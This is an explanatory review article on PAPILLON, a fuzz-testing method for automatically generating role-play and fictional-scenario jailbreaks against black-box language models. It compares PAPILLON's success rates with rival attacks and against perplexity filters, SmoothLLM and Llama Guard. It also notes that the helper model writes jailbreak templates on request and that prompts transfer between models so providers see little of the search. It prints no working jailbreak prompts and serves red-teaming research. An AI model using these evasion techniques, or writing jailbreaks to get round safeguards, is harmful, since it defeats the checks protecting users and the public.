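# PAPILLON: Fuzz Testing for Black-Box Jailbreaks of Language Models

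## What PAPILLON is and how its search works

PAPILLON is an automated method for finding jailbreaks in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) based the method on fuzz testing, which finds software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for failures. They modelled it on GPTFuzzer, a jailbreak fuzzer that needs a stock of human-written jailbreaks, but PAPILLON starts with none and has a helper language model write them. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) use the same name for an unrelated method that reduces the personal information users reveal to commercial models.

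### Jailbreaks, black-box access and fuzz testing

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. But a model that refuses a plain request may answer it when it is placed inside other text, such as a story in which a character needs the answer. Researchers call this surrounding text a template when it can be reused with different requests. The tester inserts a request into a slot in the template and sends the resulting prompt to the model under test, called the target model.

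In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) labelled replies by hand as one of four kinds. In a full refusal, the model declines outright. In a partial refusal, it takes on the role that the template assigns but withholds the forbidden content. In partial compliance, it supplies the content with a warning, and in full compliance it supplies the content without one. They counted both kinds of compliance as jailbreaks because both include the forbidden content.

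PAPILLON needs only black-box access to the model it tests. The tester can send prompts and read replies, as anyone with an account at a commercial AI service can. The tester cannot see anything inside the model, such as its parameters or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which some other attacks use to choose changes to a prompt. Gong and colleagues also assume that the tester does not know how the developer trained the model or what defences protect it. The tester works within a query budget, the most queries that one request may use before it counts as a failure.

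Miller and colleagues proposed fuzz testing for ordinary software in 1990. A fuzzer starts with one or more sample inputs, called seeds. It picks a seed, alters it, and runs the program on the altered version. If the program crashes or runs code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the altered input to its pool of seeds. It then repeats the process. The search builds on inputs that have already worked, so no one needs to know in advance why the program fails.

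This scheme does not fit language models well. When a model's safeguards fail, it produces a fluent reply like any other instead of crashing, so something has to read the reply and decide whether it is a jailbreak. A tester with black-box access cannot see which parts of the system an input has exercised, so the fuzzer loses one of its usual signs of progress. Conventional fuzzers also make random changes to binary or structured data, and random changes to a paragraph of English mostly produce nonsense.

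### GPTFuzzer: mutating templates that people wrote

Yu and colleagues addressed these problems in 2023 with GPTFuzzer. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) presented a later version at the USENIX Security Symposium in *LLM-Fuzzer*.

The researchers started from the observation that a handwritten jailbreak template worked on an older version of ChatGPT but failed on a newer one. When they added some new text to the template, it worked on both. Safety training had apparently covered the known template but not close variants of it, and people write templates too slowly to test every variant by hand.

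GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates. At each step it selects one and has a language model alter it. The model can write a new template in a similar style, merge two templates, add text at the beginning, condense the template, or reword it. Using a language model keeps the altered text readable, and because the model samples its words, the same instruction produces different results each time. GPTFuzzer then inserts a request into the template, sends the prompt to the target, and passes the reply to a classifier. It adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest.

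How much mutation helps depends on the target model. Against ChatGPT, the original handwritten templates needed little improvement, since at least one of the 77 worked for each of 100 test requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with extensive safety training, was more resistant. The original templates worked for 54 of the 100 requests, with an average of fewer than one successful template per request.

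### What Gong and colleagues objected to

Gong and colleagues object that someone has to find suitable templates for the pool, which takes time and is hardest for new kinds of request where few examples exist. They also argue that GPTFuzzer's changes stay too close to the original templates and ignore the particular request, so many of the variants are redundant.

The GPTFuzzer work partly answers this. In 2023, Yu and colleagues reported success rates above 90% even from poor starting templates. For the 2024 version, they chose 100 test requests that none of their 77 templates could get either of two target models to answer, to show how little the fuzzer depends on templates that already work. The fuzzer can evidently succeed with a weak pool of templates, but people still have to write and collect them, and PAPILLON tries to work without such a pool.

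Another complaint is cost, because commercial services charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) and handwritten jailbreaks tend to be long. Gong and colleagues calculated the cost of reaching a 30% success rate on ten requests to GPT-4. GPTFuzzer needed an average of 44.6 queries at 534 tokens each, for about $22.55. PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's replies, needed 84.5 queries at 68.3 tokens, for about $11.78. By these figures, GPTFuzzer sent roughly four times as many prompt tokens but cost about twice as much, so prompt length explains only part of the cost.

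Finally, some attacks add strings of characters that no person would write. This text has high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it a very low probability, so a filter can catch it.

PAPILLON is designed to address these complaints. A language model is given the request and writes each template as ordinary prose, with a default limit of 200 tokens. Gong and colleagues limit the length during writing because they found that finished prompts often stopped working when compressed.

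### Two stages and three operators

PAPILLON keeps the fuzzer's cycle of selecting, altering, testing and storing templates, but starts with an empty seed pool. The tester supplies a list of requests and a helper model, the mutator, which writes and alters the templates. Gong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the mutator.

In the *pre-jailbreak* stage, PAPILLON takes the requests one at a time and makes a few attempts at each. For every attempt, the mutator writes a new template around the request, with no earlier template to copy from. If the judge accepts the target's reply, the template goes into the pool and the request is finished. If every attempt fails, the request is left for the next stage. These attempts count towards the query total.

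The *final-jailbreak* stage handles the remaining requests using the pool of stored templates. On each attempt, PAPILLON selects a template from the pool, has the mutator produce a new one for the current request, and sends the result to the target. Each successful template joins the pool immediately, so later requests have more templates available than earlier ones. The search for a request ends when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

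The mutator has three operators:

- **Role-play** gives the target a character to play in a scenario where the request comes up.
- **Contextualization** places the request in a fictional setting, such as science fiction or mythology.
- **Expand** takes a stored template that has already worked and adds a short opening that ties it to the new request.

Role-play and contextualization need only the request, so they can run from the beginning. Expand needs a stored template, so it runs only in the final-jailbreak stage, where templates that worked on easy requests help with hard ones. If the target refused everything in the pre-jailbreak stage, the final-jailbreak stage would also start with an empty pool, and there would be no template to expand.

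PAPILLON does not discover jailbreaks from scratch, even though its pool starts empty. Handwritten templates already routinely used assigned roles and invented scenarios. Gong and colleagues chose these devices and wrote the instructions for the mutator to use them. They acknowledge this reliance on human knowledge and call it minimal. That seems fair if it refers to labour, since a tester no longer has to collect or edit templates, but it is more doubtful if it refers to where the ideas come from.

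The mutator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is a commercial model with safety training, yet it writes these templates when asked. Gong and colleagues consider this in itself a limitation of current safety training.

### Choosing which template to reuse

Once the pool holds several templates, PAPILLON by default selects which one to try next using MCTS-Explore, a procedure taken unchanged from GPTFuzzer. Always choosing the template with the best record would concentrate queries on whichever one happened to succeed early, and choosing at random would waste queries on poor templates.

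The procedure rests on a score with two parts. In the simplest version that Yu and colleagues give, it is

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward, where a success earns a reward and a failure earns nothing. $N$ is the number of selections so far across the pool, $n$ is the number of times this template has been selected, and $c$ is a constant that weights the second term. That term is large for a template the search has rarely selected and shrinks as the search selects that template more often.

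For example, suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 selections. Template A has an average reward of 0.6 over 40 tries, and template B has 0.3 over 4 tries. A scores about 1.07 and B about 1.66, so the search selects B next despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 0.3, its score drops below A's after about eleven more tries, and the search returns to A.

MCTS-Explore applies this kind of score to a tree of templates, in which each template sits above the ones made from it. The search starts at the top and takes the highest-scoring branch at each fork. Standard Monte Carlo tree search always continues to the end of a branch, so it would never select an older template that already has descendants. Yu and colleagues added a small chance of stopping early so that it can. They also reduce the reward for successes deep in the tree, down to a fixed minimum, which makes the search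 less likely to keep using a single family of templates.

The selection step probably matters less in PAPILLON than in GPTFuzzer. All five of GPTFuzzer's operators rework stored templates, but as Gong and colleagues describe PAPILLON's operators, only the expand operator does so.

### The two-level judge

The search depends on a judge to decide whether a reply is a jailbreak. If the judge labels a harmless or irrelevant reply a jailbreak, the search stops too soon on that request and stores a template that does not work. If it misses a real jailbreak, the search discards a good template and uses more queries.

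PAPILLON's judge has two levels. The first is a small classifier that screens each reply for harmful content. It is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model that needs little computing power. According to the project's code archive, *PAPILLON* (2025), it is the same classifier that Yu and colleagues trained for GPTFuzzer. They labelled 7,700 ChatGPT replies by hand and trained the classifier on four fifths of them. On the remaining fifth, its labels matched the human ones 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4, and it took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took nearly an hour and a half.

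The classifier does not check whether a harmful reply is relevant to the request. For example, the target model may respond to an elaborate story with a lurid scene that doesn't answer the question. Replies that the classifier flags therefore go to a second level, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scores them from 1 to 10 for both harm and relevance. The other replies skip this level, which reduces the number of calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

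The pass mark is 8. Gong and colleagues settled on it after reading replies at different scores. From 4 upwards they found harmful content, but below 7 it was sometimes only loosely connected with the request. At 8, most replies were both harmful and to the point. (Their definition of the success rate, in an appendix, asks for a score greater than 8, which does not quite match the main text.)

If the classifier misses a jailbreak, the reply never reaches the second level, whatever the pass mark. In the GPTFuzzer tests, which used ChatGPT's responses to the 77 handwritten templates, the classifier missed about 6% of the replies that people had labelled as jailbreaks. PAPILLON produces different templates and targets other models, so the classifier's miss rate in PAPILLON could be higher or lower.

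### Publication and release

Gong and colleagues first released the work in September 2024 as "Effective and Evasive Fuzz Testing-Driven Jailbreaking Attacks against LLMs". By 24 January 2025, the date of the code archive, they had renamed it PAPILLON. The eight authors, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and from Wuhan and Zhejiang Universities in China, presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle in August 2025.

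The research team released PAPILLON's code but kept the successful prompts within the team. It also reports notifying the developers of the affected models and suggesting mitigations. Withholding the prompts keeps a ready-made set of jailbreaks out of circulation, but anyone can still generate new ones by running the code and making the necessary queries.

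## The authors' comparison with GPTFuzzer and other attacks

Gong and colleagues tested PAPILLON on seven language models from 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro are commercial. The other four, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, Baichuan2-7B and Guanaco-7B, are small models that anyone can download and run. All seven are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about how well PAPILLON would work against current models.

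The team took its test requests from a subset of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that many jailbreak researchers use. Each attack could query the target model up to 100 times per request.

Besides GPTFuzzer and PAIR, the comparison included three other attacks:

- **TAP** builds on PAIR. At each step a helper model writes several variations of the prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted away from the request before the target sees them.
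- **GCG** adds a string of characters to the request. It improves the string using the target's gradients, which are internal values showing how a small change to the input would affect the output.
- **AutoDAN** uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising prompts. It needs the probabilities that the target assigns to possible next words.

GCG and AutoDAN need information from inside the target, so the team could run them only on the four open models.

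During the search, the attacks used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write prompts and judge replies. GPT-4 then assessed the results, including whether each reply was relevant to the request. Using a different model for the final assessment makes it harder for an attack to score well just by finding replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo misjudges.

The team also compared the judge's scores with human judgements. People agreed that all 166 PAPILLON prompts scoring 8 or more, and two of the three scoring 7, had produced jailbreaks. The reported scores start at 6, so this check could find false positives but not jailbreaks that the judge had scored below 6.

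### Success rates

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack finds at least one jailbreak:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{N_S}{N_T} \times 100\%$$

Here $N_T$ is the number of requests and $N_S$ is the number for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that allowing more attempts raises a rate of this kind, because it counts requests rather than attempts. For example, an attack with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on about 63% of requests within 100 attempts. A rate of 80% therefore does not mean that 80% of PAPILLON's prompts work.

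The table gives the results for all seven models. The last column is the difference between PAPILLON and whichever rival did best.

| Target model | PAPILLON | GPTFuzzer | Best of the other four attacks | PAPILLON's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 22% | 12% (PAIR) | 58 |
| Gemini-Pro | 82% | 10% | 12% (PAIR) | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 88% | 52% (PAIR) | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% | 38% | 52% (TAP) | 6 |
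| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 90% | 72% (PAIR) | 10 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 100% | 40% | 58% (GCG) | 42 |
| Guanaco-7B | 98% | 18% | 48% (TAP) | 50 |

PAPILLON has the highest rate on every model, but its lead varies widely. The abstract lists the three commercial models and puts PAPILLON's lead over existing attacks at "more than 60%". In percentage points, the lead exceeds 60 only on Gemini-Pro. It is just under 60 on GPT-4 and only 2 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the claim means a relative increase, it also holds for GPT-4, where PAPILLON's rate is more than three times GPTFuzzer's, but still not for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

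The abstract also gives a success rate of 74% for Gemini-Pro, but the table gives 82%. The lower figure is still in the abstract on the conference website. An earlier draft had 74% in its main table too, with an average of 25.03 queries instead of 19.02. The team apparently revised the result without updating the abstract. Either figure is far above the 12% for PAIR, the next-best attack on that model.

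### Which leads are larger than the noise

Every success rate in the paper is a multiple of 2 percentage points, which suggests that the team used 50 requests. The paper doesn't state the number, but Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) had already used a 50-request subset of AdvBench to test TAP in *Tree of Attacks*.

On GPT-4, PAPILLON succeeded on 40 of 50 requests (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%), and GPTFuzzer succeeded on 11 (22%, with an interval of about 13% to 35%). The intervals are far apart, so the choice of requests is very unlikely to explain the gap. PAPILLON's leads on Gemini-Pro, Baichuan2 and Guanaco are also too large to attribute to a small sample.

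The other leads are less secure. PAPILLON succeeded on one more request than GPTFuzzer on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on three more than TAP on Llama-2. Its leads over GPTFuzzer on Llama-2 (ten requests) and Vicuna (five) are borderline, and a larger test could plausibly confirm or erase them.

Results also vary when the same attack runs again on the same requests, because the mutator writes different templates each time. Gong and colleagues didn't report repeated runs of the main comparison, but their test of different query budgets gives some idea of the variation. On Gemini-Pro, PAPILLON's success rate was 82% with a budget of 100 queries, 72% with 125 and 68% with 150. A larger budget should not lower the success rate, since it only lets the search continue for longer, so the drop of 14 points, or seven requests, suggests variation between runs. The draft had 74% for the 100-query run and the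 same figures for the other two, so some of the drop may come from the revision of that figure, but the two versions of the run still differ by 8 points.

GPT-4's rate was more stable at these larger budgets, at 80%, 76% and 78%. It varied more in a test of prompt length, where it was 78% with a limit of 100 tokens, 66% with 150 and 80% with 200.

For both GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, the main table reports the run with the highest success rate among the five budgets tested. Another run might well be a few points lower on GPT-4 and perhaps 10 or more points lower on Gemini-Pro. PAPILLON would still be well ahead of the rival attacks as the authors ran them.

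### How well the rival attacks ran

A more serious doubt is that the PAPILLON paper's results for TAP differ widely from those reported by TAP's developers, Mehrotra and colleagues. In the PAPILLON paper, TAP succeeds on 2% of requests to GPT-4, while Mehrotra and colleagues reported 90% on the same version, with an average of 28.8 queries. They also reported 96% on Gemini-Pro, compared with 4% in the PAPILLON paper, and 76% on an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 6%. On Llama-2, their rate was lower, at 4% compared with 52%.

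The PAPILLON paper reports a success rate of 12% for PAIR on each of GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60% on GPT-4 and 81% on Gemini-Pro, and they had no reason to inflate the results of an attack they were trying to beat. A more lenient judge is unlikely to explain the difference, because they also had GPT-4 assess the replies and counted only a score of 10 out of 10 as a success.

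The choice of helper models may explain part of the difference. Mehrotra and colleagues, who developed TAP, used Vicuna-13B, an open model, to write prompts and GPT-4 to evaluate them during the search. In the PAPILLON comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo did both. TAP relies heavily on its evaluator to decide which prompts to discard, which to develop further and when to stop. Giving every attack the same helper is fair in one sense, but it can disadvantage an attack designed around a stronger evaluator. TAP could also make more than 100 queries per request in their setup, though its average on GPT-4 was well below that.

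GCG was also at a disadvantage, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. They allowed it 100 steps, while its developers had allowed 500. Gong and colleagues also used a stricter test of success, which they expected to lower GCG's rate.

Later tests by other researchers also rank the rival attacks differently. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 25 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 74% of requests, TAP on 58% and GPTFuzzer on 52%. The PAPILLON paper allows four times as many queries, but reports GPTFuzzer far ahead of PAIR and a success rate of only 6% for TAP. The two papers used different requests and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain why TAP did so much better with a quarter of the queries.

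Both studies found GPTFuzzer weak on stronger models. Chen and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 5% of requests to GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, while PAIR reached 61.5%. This makes PAPILLON's large lead over GPTFuzzer on GPT-4 more believable than its lead over PAIR or TAP. However, an independent comparison from 2026 ranked GPTFuzzer above PAPILLON. If TAP's 90% is right, PAPILLON's 80% on GPT-4 is not an improvement over TAP.

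### The cost of a success

Gong and colleagues measure efficiency by average queries, which they calculate only over the requests that succeeded:

$$\text{average queries} = \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i=1}^{N_S} Q_i$$

$Q_i$ is the number of queries that the attack used for the $i$-th successful request, so the average excludes queries made on failed requests. By this measure, GPTFuzzer looks more efficient than PAPILLON on GPT-4, with an average of 19.63 queries against 27.20, but it failed on 78% of the requests.

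An attack that succeeds only on the easiest requests can therefore have an excellent average query count. AutoDAN averaged 1.00 query on Llama-2, the lowest average in the comparison, but its success rate was 4%. If there were 50 requests, it succeeded on two with the first query and failed on the other 48. TAP's average of 6.00 on GPT-4 would come from a single request.

A fairer measure divides all the queries by the number of successes. If $s$ is the success rate as a fraction and every failure uses the full budget of $B$ queries, then

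$$\text{queries per success} = \text{average queries} + B \cdot \frac{1-s}{s}$$

If each attack tried 100 requests on GPT-4, PAPILLON's 80 successes would take 2,176 queries and its 20 failures would take 2,000, for a total of 4,176, or about 52 per success. GPTFuzzer's 22 successes would take only about 432 queries, but its 78 failures would take 7,800, bringing its total to about 374 per success. Counting failures therefore reverses the ranking, with PAPILLON needing about one-seventh as many queries per success as GPTFuzzer.

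The last two columns below apply this calculation to figures from the paper's main table. They are not results that the paper reports.

| Target model | Average queries, PAPILLON | Average queries, GPTFuzzer | Calculated queries per success, PAPILLON | Calculated queries per success, GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.20 | 19.63 | 52 | 374 |
| Gemini-Pro | 19.02 | 33.16 | 41 | 933 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.04 | 19.98 | 29 | 34 |
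| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.41 | 22.92 | 110 | 186 |

PAPILLON's advantage on GPT-3.5 Turbo depends on which of the paper's query counts is used. The main table gives an average of 18.04 queries on that model, but several other tables give 22.93 for what should be the same default setup, with the same 90% success rate. Using the higher figure raises PAPILLON's queries per success from 29 to 34 and eliminates its lead.

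These figures count only queries to the target. Calls to the helper models would add to the full bill.

### What the components contribute

Gong and colleagues also removed or simplified parts of PAPILLON to see how much each one mattered. On GPT-4 the results were as follows.

| Version of PAPILLON | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 27.20 |
| Role-play operator only | 34% | 49.41 |
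| Role-play and contextualization only | 46% | 46.87 |
| No pre-jailbreak stage | 74% | 19.78 |
| First-level classifier as the only judge | 40% | 26.90 |

Adding the expand operator to the other two raised the success rate from 46% to 80%, a gain of 17 requests out of 50. Expand reuses successful templates, so this is the best evidence that PAPILLON benefits from the fuzzing cycle of storing and altering them. Without expand, the method mostly writes a new template for each attempt. Even that version had about twice GPTFuzzer's success rate on GPT-4, which suggests that tailoring templates to the request also helps.

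Expand made much less difference on some other models. It added 8 points on Llama-2, 4 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2 on Guanaco, all small enough to be noise.

The pre-jailbreak stage added 6 points on GPT-4, which would be just three requests. It also added 12 points on Llama-2, 10 on Gemini-Pro and 4 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and made no difference on the remaining three models, where PAPILLON already succeeded almost every time. The stage may well help a little, but single runs on 50 requests can't establish how much. On GPT-4 it barely changes the calculated number of queries per success, which is about 55 without the stage and 52 with it.

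Adding the second level to the judge doubles the success rate on GPT-4 from 40% to 80%, even though it makes the judge stricter. This is because PAPILLON stops working on a request once the judge accepts a reply. The classifier alone accepts some irrelevant replies, which the final assessment then marks as failures. The second level rejects such replies during the search, so PAPILLON keeps trying and may find a real jailbreak.

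GPTFuzzer's developers designed it to use the same classifier as its only judge. Gong and colleagues write that the rival attacks also used GPT-3.5 Turbo for judging. If GPTFuzzer still stopped based on the classifier alone, some of its failures would come from stopping too early.

Comparing GPTFuzzer with the classifier-only version of PAPILLON gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. On Gemini-Pro, PAPILLON would still be far ahead, at 42% against 10%. On GPT-4 its lead would shrink to 40% against 22%, a difference of borderline statistical significance with 50 requests. On Llama-2 the two would be almost level, at 36% and 38%, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo GPTFuzzer would lead by 88% to 74%.

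## The authors' tests of stealth, defences and transfer

Gong and colleagues call their jailbreaks "stealthy" in the PAPILLON paper's title. That could mean that the prompts read like ordinary writing, that they pass automatic filters, or that the company running the model doesn't notice the search for them. They tested the first two but not the third.

### How natural the prompts read

Thirty volunteers rated 50 PAPILLON prompts and 50 handwritten prompts from GPTFuzzer's collection on a scale from 1 to 5. Both sets covered the same requests, and the team shuffled them together. PAPILLON's prompts averaged 4.60 for naturalness, meaning readability, and the handwritten ones averaged 3.66. The volunteers also rated how easily they could see why each prompt would get around a model's safeguards, and PAPILLON's prompts scored 4.64 to the handwritten prompts' 3.98.

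The volunteers did not rate prompts from PAIR or TAP, which also use a language model to write their prompts, so the ratings don't show that PAPILLON's prompts read more naturally than those of its closest rivals. The second score may even count against stealth, because a human moderator who can easily see how a prompt works could probably recognise it as a jailbreak attempt.

### Perplexity

Automatic filters often rely on perplexity. To calculate it, a language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

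$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \cdots + \ln p_N}{N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the length of the text in words, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities the model gave to each word in turn. A perplexity of 35 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely words. Garbled text scores far higher. Alon and Kamfonas, who developed the filter used in the PAPILLON tests, found that nearly 90% of GCG's strings scored above 1,000, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) note in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

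A simple filter lets a prompt through only if its perplexity is below a set threshold. PAPILLON's prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo had a mean perplexity of 34.61, below the average threshold of 58.83 that Gong and colleagues report. They don't explain how they arrived at this threshold, and the mean doesn't show how many prompts exceed it. Their tests with working defences are more informative.

### Success rates with defences in place

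The team tested three defences, alone and in two combinations:

- **The perplexity filter** uses both perplexity and length, because short but harmless prompts can also have high perplexity.
- **SmoothLLM** makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the target's replies. Its developers designed it for attacks such as GCG, whose strings usually stop working after a few characters change. Gong and colleagues used ten copies and changed 20% of the characters.
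- **Llama Guard** is a classifier from Meta, based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. It can check both prompts and replies, but in these tests it checked only prompts.

The table shows PAPILLON's success rate under each defence. Gong and colleagues did not report results for Gemini-Pro with Llama Guard or with either combination.

| Target model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard | Perplexity filter and SmoothLLM | SmoothLLM and Llama Guard |
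|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 80% | 78% | 64% | 80% | 52% |
| Gemini-Pro | 82% | 72% | 58% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 80% | 70% | 64% | 80% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Guanaco-7B | 98% | 88% | 98% | 96% | 86% | 84% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that PAPILLON is robust to state-of-the-art defences. This holds fairly well for the four open models, where no single defence lowered the attack's success rate by more than 10 points. It also holds for GPT-4 with the perplexity filter or SmoothLLM.

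The claim is weaker for the other results on commercial models. The paper describes SmoothLLM's effect as "only a slight drop", but PAPILLON's success rate fell by 20 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24 on Gemini-Pro. Llama Guard lowered it by 26 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16 on GPT-4. Llama Guard and SmoothLLM together prevented more than a third of PAPILLON's successes on GPT-4. The attack still succeeded on at least half of the requests in every test on a commercial model.

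Drops of 20 points or more are probably too large to be sampling noise, although PAPILLON's undefended success rate on Gemini-Pro varied so much between runs that the size of the drop on that model is uncertain. Smaller differences mean little. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, PAPILLON's success rate rose from 70% against SmoothLLM alone to 80% when the team added a perplexity filter in front of it, even though an extra filter should not make an attack more successful.

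The paper also leaves unclear whether PAPILLON ran a new search against each defended model or reused prompts that had worked without the defence. A new search could adapt to the defence, while reusing old prompts would only show how many still worked.

Gong and colleagues write in their introduction that PAPILLON's lead over earlier attacks is especially large when defences are in place. But they report no results for any other attack against these defences, so they give no evidence that PAPILLON gets past them more often than PAIR or TAP would.

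The authors also do not report how often the defences block harmless prompts. A filter could stop every jailbreak by rejecting every prompt, so the attack's success rate against a defence is hard to interpret without the defence's false-alarm rate. For example, a stricter perplexity threshold would catch more of PAPILLON's prompts but also more ordinary writing.

### How newer safeguards handle similar jailbreaks

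All three defences date from 2023. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these defences and newer ones against other jailbreaks written in ordinary language. None reports a test of PAPILLON, so they offer only indirect evidence about it.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), supports the finding that perplexity filters and SmoothLLM do little against fluent prompts. They ran LLM-Fuzzer, the later version of GPTFuzzer, against Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded on 49% of requests with no defence, 48% with a perplexity filter and 50% with SmoothLLM.

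Pratap and colleagues tried 100 jailbreaks, most of them from public sources, on six newer open models. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 11.5% with a perplexity filter. The filter flagged none of the prompts, so it can't have caused the slightly lower rate. The choice of model mattered much more than the defence, since four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even without one.

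Llama Guard also misses many disguised requests. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), it blocked about 82% of plain unsafe requests but only 57% when the same requests were inside jailbreak prompts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LLM-Fuzzer still succeeded on 45% of requests when Llama Guard checked the prompts, and on 39% when it checked the replies.

Three newer classifiers, Prompt Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, did far better, cutting LLM-Fuzzer's success rate to 0% or 1% when they screened prompts. This doesn't mean they would stop PAPILLON, which, unlike LLM-Fuzzer, doesn't start from handwritten templates. Prompt Guard caught every LLM-Fuzzer prompt but let through 94% of those from TAP, which doesn't use such templates either. WildGuard let through only 6% of TAP's prompts, so a classifier can catch both kinds.

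Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in *JailbreakRadar*, which tested 17 attacks on nine models. With eight defences running together, GPTFuzzer's average success rate fell from 58% to zero, PAIR's from 64% to 16%, and TAP's from 65% to 19%. The researchers argue that attacks based on a fixed set of templates are easy to detect because their prompts resemble one another. The 16% and 19% may overstate the attacks' success, however, because the test set included many mild requests and the models answered 42% of all the requests without a jailbreak.

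Like PAIR and TAP, PAPILLON starts without handwritten templates, so a classifier trained on well-known jailbreaks might miss its prompts. But it also reuses its own successful templates and relies heavily on role-play and fictional settings. Its prompts may therefore be similar enough to one another for a classifier to learn to recognise them.

### Safeguards on commercial models

Some AI companies now use more elaborate defences than any Gong and colleagues tested. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. This could help against a prompt that hides a request in a story, since the reply may be plainly harmful even when the prompt seems innocent.

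In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. People trying to break it made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. A jailbreak strategy counted only if it alone got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. This is a much harder test than PAPILLON's, which requires only one successful prompt for one request. The system also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while PAPILLON's test requests covered a much wider range of topics.

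Some companies protect their models against jailbreaks much better than others. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four leading models with an automated toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques. It looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given area, such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the group found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found one for under $300 each. FAR.AI cautions that its results for the stronger models cover only the attacks it ran.

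The UK government's AI Security Institute also found improvement. The time its testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests rose from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested remained vulnerable (UKTN, 2025).

Stricter safeguards can also block more legitimate use. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block some harmless requests close to dangerous subjects. It later announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that, after an update, about 85% fewer biology questions were diverted to a less capable model. Anyone testing PAPILLON against such a system would need to report both the jailbreaks the system stopped and the ordinary questions it blocked.

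### Transfer between models

If a jailbreak found on one model also works on another, a tester could search on a private copy of an open model and send only the successful prompts to a commercial service. The provider would then see very little of the search. For each of the seven models, Gong and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded on it and tried them on the other six to find out how often jailbreaks transfer.

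GPT-4 was fairly resistant to prompts found on other models, which had success rates between 6% and 16%. Prompts found on GPT-4 did much better on most of the other models, with success rates of 78% on Baichuan2, 76% on Vicuna, 66% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 46% on Guanaco and 34% on Gemini-Pro, but only 2% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A prompt that gets past a more capable model therefore won't necessarily work on a smaller one with different safety training.

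These percentages seem to be shares of all the test requests, including those for which PAPILLON found no working prompt on the original model, because the table repeats PAPILLON's overall success rate, such as 58% for Llama-2, when the original and target models are the same. If so, the figures understate how well successful prompts transfer. PAPILLON succeeded on 80% of requests to GPT-4, so a rate of 66% on GPT-3.5 Turbo would mean that more than four in five of the successful prompts also worked there. The 14% rate from Llama-2 to GPT-4 would mean that about one in four transferred.

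The team also tried successful templates on two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images as well as text. Success rates ranged from 62% to 76%. The paper doesn't report how often these models answered the same requests without a template, so it's unclear how much the templates contributed.

### Whether a provider would notice

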